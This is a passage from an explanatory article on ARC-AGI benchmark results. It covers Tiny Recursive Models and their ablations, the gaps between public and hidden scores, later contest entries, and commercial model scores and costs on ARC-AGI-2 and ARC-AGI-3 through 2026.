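repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:  z ← network(x, y, z)
        y ← network(y, z)
    in training: compare y with the correct answer and adjust the weights
```

One network does both jobs, taking the question x as input only when it updates z. Training backpropagates errors through all seven network passes of the last inner round. The stopping rule is also simpler, using only an estimate of whether the answer is already correct, which avoids the extra pass that HRM needs.

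The network has only two layers, but the loop makes it behave like a very deep one. Six updates of z and one of y pass through 7 × 2 = 14 layers. Three rounds bring the total to 42 layers, and 16 improvement steps bring it to 672. HRM uses four-layer networks with three updates per round, two rounds and 16 improvement steps, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers. TRM therefore has more effective depth than HRM, with about a quarter of the parameters.

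Jolicoeur-Martineau tested most of these choices on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 training examples and 423,000 test puzzles.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's more complex stopping rule | 86.1% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights during training | 79.9% |
| Four layers and fewer updates of z | 79.5% |
| Latent state z split into six parts | 77.6% |
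| Self-attention added | 74.7% |
| Two rounds of two updates of z | 73.7% |
| One state in place of y and z | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for tracing errors | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

Restoring the shortcut has by far the largest effect, removing almost all of TRM's lead over HRM. Keeping y and z separate also matters in this design, though *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a successor that works with one state and a skip connection. The four-layer version does worse than the full model, even though it is slightly deeper in total. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when examples are scarce, which would fit this result, but acknowledges having no theory to support this.

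These results may not carry over to ARC. Self-attention, which lets each cell draw on every other cell, lowers the Sudoku score by almost 13 points but raises the ARC-AGI-1 score from 29.6% to 44.6% and the score on large mazes from 0% to 85.3%. The paper has no ARC ablations for the other choices in the table, but it does compare whole systems. A 27-million-parameter network that predicts the answer directly solves 21.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 test inputs, and HRM solves 40.3%.

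### What the networks train on

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained one TRM network on many puzzles at once: 800 from ARC-AGI-1, or 1,120 for the ARC-AGI-2 experiment, plus 160 from ConceptARC. With 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, training took about three days on four H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. ARC Prize nevertheless groups TRM and HRM with CompressARC as networks that start from scratch on one puzzle and learn "using only examples of that task", a description that is accurate for CompressARC but not for TRM.

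The ARC-AGI-1 total includes the evaluation puzzles. TRM must train on their demonstration pairs to learn a useful embedding for each puzzle. An embedding is a list of numbers that the network receives with the test input, in place of the demonstrations.

| | Latent program network | CompressARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 178 million | 76,000 | 7 million |
| Training data | Generated examples of the public training puzzles | The puzzle it is solving | Training and evaluation puzzles, plus ConceptARC |
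| What it fits to each puzzle | A point of 256 numbers | A whole network | An embedding, with weights shared by all puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set | 15.5% | 20% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Not reported | 4% | 7.8% |

CompressARC shows that a network can learn from a single puzzle, and TRM shows that training on roughly a thousand puzzles and many altered copies of them can replace internet-scale pretraining. Jolicoeur-Martineau did not test how much TRM gains from the other puzzles and how much from the demonstrations of the one it is solving.

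The training data also matters for the paper's comparison with language models. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0%) and lower than Grok 4 (66.7%). But TRM had been trained for days on the demonstrations of the same puzzles, and it can't do anything except solve such puzzles. Its small parameter count doesn't show that it can learn new tasks with little training.

TRM and CompressARC both score about four fifths lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Small recursive networks may be more useful on ARC-AGI-2 as part of a larger system. According to ARC Prize, the best-scoring entry of the 2025 contest combined TRM-based components with a model that used test-time training.

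## Outside checks: hidden tests, repeat studies and later contests

Most of the scores so far come from the researchers' own tests on public puzzles, which they could study while designing their systems. Hidden puzzles, experiments by other people and later contests are more independent checks.

### Public and hidden scores

The combination of Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training with Li and colleagues' program-writing model scored 62.8% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 15.3 points. The organisers treated a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the developers had, perhaps unintentionally, fitted the system to the public puzzles. But the two sets may also differ in difficulty, and a harder semi-private set would lower the score even without overfitting.

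The ARChitects' results have a similar gap. Their later system solved 71.6% of the public puzzles, while their contest entry scored 56.0% on the semi-private set and 53.5% on the private one. The comparison is rough because some of the difference comes from improvements they made after the contest. A gap in both teams' results makes it plausible that the hidden puzzles are harder, but both teams had developed their systems on the public set, so overfitting is still possible.

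Public and hidden scores are easier to compare on ARC-AGI-2 because the organisers matched its sets by human accuracy. But each set has only 120 puzzles, so one puzzle is worth 0.8 percentage points. TRM's 7.8% is about nine puzzles and CompressARC's 4% is about five, so a few lucky answers could reverse the order of two such systems.

### Does a small network need a loop?

TRM passes its answer through the same network many times. In August 2025, before the TRM paper came out, ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an ablation of HRM, the model that TRM simplifies. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary in the TRM paper, deep supervision, the repeated correction of answers during training, raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. Replacing an ordinary single pass with the nested updates of HRM's fast and slow networks raised accuracy much less, from 35.7% to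 39.0%.

A simpler system has since matched TRM without a loop. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the standard architecture behind language models, trained from scratch. It turns each input-output pair into a sequence and learns to predict each item from the ones before it. Its training data includes the evaluation puzzles' demonstration pairs, and each puzzle has its own learned embedding, as in TRM.

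The transformer solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2, close to TRM's 44.6% and 7.8%. It trained in an hour and a half on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. TRM trained for three days on four H100s, or 288 processor-hours on more powerful hardware.

So a small network can reach this level without recursion. The loop may still help TRM, because the two systems differ in other ways, including that Vakde's network also learns to predict the input grids. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a post on an earlier version, Vakde credits this change with large savings in time and cost and names CompressARC as the only previous system to do the same. Vakde also warns that confirming the reasons behind the design would take many more ablations. Since both TRM and Vakde's network train on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations and learn an embedding for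 each puzzle, those shared steps may explain more of the score than the loop does.

### Combining different kinds of solver

Li and colleagues found that program writing and direct prediction solve partly different puzzles. AlexNot, a 2026 solver that Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, provides a rough test of the same idea on ARC-AGI-2. It has no neural network. It uses evolutionary search to look for the program that best compresses a puzzle, applying the principle behind CompressARC to explicit programs.

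AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 16 of 120, at $0.000035 each. It finishes all 240 contest puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves almost the whole twelve-hour limit for a second solver. Case and Danger paired it with NVARC, the top entry of 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

NVARC had scored 24.03% on the private set. The combined score would have stayed near 24% if the two solvers had solved exactly the same kinds of puzzle, and risen to about 37% if there had been no overlap. The result is roughly in the middle, which would mean that NVARC had missed about half of the puzzles AlexNot could solve. Li and colleagues found a similar proportion for their two models. But these three scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the right baseline is NVARC's own score on the same leaderboard. If that was above 24%, AlexNot contributed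 less.

Case and Danger also tested the approach outside ARC. A variant of AlexNot recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. None of the six main winners was tried on a problem this far from puzzles and language tasks.

### From papers to winning entries

If an idea from a paper is useful, later teams should adopt it. Test-time training has the clearest record of adoption, and ARC Prize credits it for the top scores of both 2024 and 2025. The ARChitects used it in the same contest for which Akyürek and colleagues wrote their paper, so the 2024 score reflects parallel work rather than adoption. In 2025, NVARC started from the ARChitects' published entry and added a large amount of synthetic training data. NVIDIA, which employs both team members, says they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model. The team also added components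 based on TRM, whose paper was weeks old when the contest closed.

The other leading entries of 2025 drew on similar ideas. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model that repeatedly refines its own output and scores candidates across altered copies of the puzzle. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using test-time training and voting across altered copies. McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) applied the approach of the 2024 language-model entries to TRM.

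Two other award-winning ideas, searching a latent program space and training a language model on its own failed programs, don't appear in ARC Prize's descriptions of the three leading entries. This may be due more to the contest's computing limits than to weaknesses in the ideas. SOAR's best result used 30,000 programs per puzzle from five language models, which is hard to fit into the contest's twelve hours on four modest processors.

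### Knowledge of the puzzle format

Commercial models have improved much faster than contest entries, and the organisers suspect that familiarity with ARC puzzles accounts for part of this. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, it sent the grids as plain digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The organisers concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material.

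If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model that has studied many public ones can learn which kinds of rule to expect, even if it has never seen a private one. Private test sets protect against memorised answers but not against this kind of learning. The organisers said they couldn't tell whether it was happening by accident or on purpose, or how much it raised scores.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it needs. People can solve every game. The best commercial model initially scored 0.50%, according to R&D World.

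The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for Opus 5, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Tested in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
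| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solve around 80% of the grid puzzles and almost nothing in the games. Much of their ability may be specific to the grid format. But the games also require exploration and memory over many moves, so a model could fail them even if its reasoning on grids were entirely general.

The models at the top of the table now do well on both, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around them. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports 62.7% for that model in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal reports 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and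 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%.

Developers can also train for a new format once it is public. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by a much smaller margin on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

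Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to such games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Two games are too few to settle which explanation is right.

### Cost per puzzle

Contest entries and commercial models also differ greatly in cost. The first five rows of the table date from 2025. The cost in the last row is an upper limit, based on the $50 budget for 120 puzzles that ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives for Kaggle entries.

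| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest entry | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | about $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the same loop | Close to 54% | about $60 |
| Fields Model, contest entry of 2026 | 91.25% | at most $0.42 |

NVARC's model outperformed some larger models, but the best were more accurate by the time ARC Prize announced the results. NVIDIA was therefore only partly right to describe it as outperforming far larger and more expensive models. NVARC's model did cost less, at about $0.83 for each puzzle it solved, compared with $2.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and $5.85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

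The company Poetiq built the refinement loop, which repeatedly checks and revises a commercial model's answers. On 100 puzzles, it would solve 23 more than Gemini 3 Pro alone and cost about $3,000 more, or roughly $130 for each extra solution. The organisers expected model providers to eventually build general versions of such loops into their products. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% by itself. That fits the expectation, but it's impossible to tell from the score whether a built-in loop or another improvement was responsible.

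GPT-6 Astra cost less to test on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort than at medium, because it finished the games in fewer moves. In the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and cost $48,090, while at maximum effort it scored 62.7% and cost $26,098.

### The organisers' forecasts

In 2024 the organisers argued that progress toward general intelligence needed new ideas. On 20 December, two weeks after announcing the contest's winners, they reported that OpenAI's o3 preview had scored 88% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. This was above the 85% target, but o3 used far more computing than a contest entry may use. The result ended ARC-AGI-1's usefulness as a measure of the best models, but it doesn't contradict the organisers' argument, because they came to regard reasoning models such as o3 as an invention comparable to the language model. However, the new idea came from a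 company rather than from the open research that the contest was meant to encourage.

A year later they made a more specific prediction. They wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% on puzzles in the format of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but that matching human efficiency still required new science. The best contest entry at that point solved 24.03%.

The accuracy half of this prediction held up well. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in the 2026 contest. The best, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, reached 91.25%, or about 110 of the 120 puzzles, compared with NVARC's 29. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the score and calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The award alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page give the Grand Prize to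 the top score in this final year, whatever that score is.

The efficiency half looks weaker. Chen's system ran offline within Kaggle's limits, so a high score no longer requires the spending that o3 or Poetiq's loop needed. But the organisers' idea of efficiency also includes how much experience a system needs before it can learn something new. Running cost excludes the cost of training and doesn't measure how many puzzles the system had seen beforehand.

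Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, both of which featured in the 2024 papers. This suggests that the teams advanced more through engineering than through new ideas, although a one-line summary doesn't show how much was new in the details. Better pretrained models may also have helped, since NVARC's entry had already been built on one.

One result from 2026 is easier to interpret because it did not depend on a large pretrained model. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, higher than NVARC a year earlier and far higher than TRM's 7.8% on the public set. Methods for small networks, their training data, or both must therefore have improved.

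The organisers had also expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. Within months, commercial models' scores on it rose from 0.50% to nearly 100%, at least with provider adapters. Their developers have not published enough to show what caused the improvement. In the open contest, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and nobody claimed its $700,000 Grand Prize. In the first-place paper of 2026, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, a model can write code to search a complete record of what it has observed and done.

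ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a step change but not proof of general intelligence, because the games are bounded and always respond to the same action in the same way. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.
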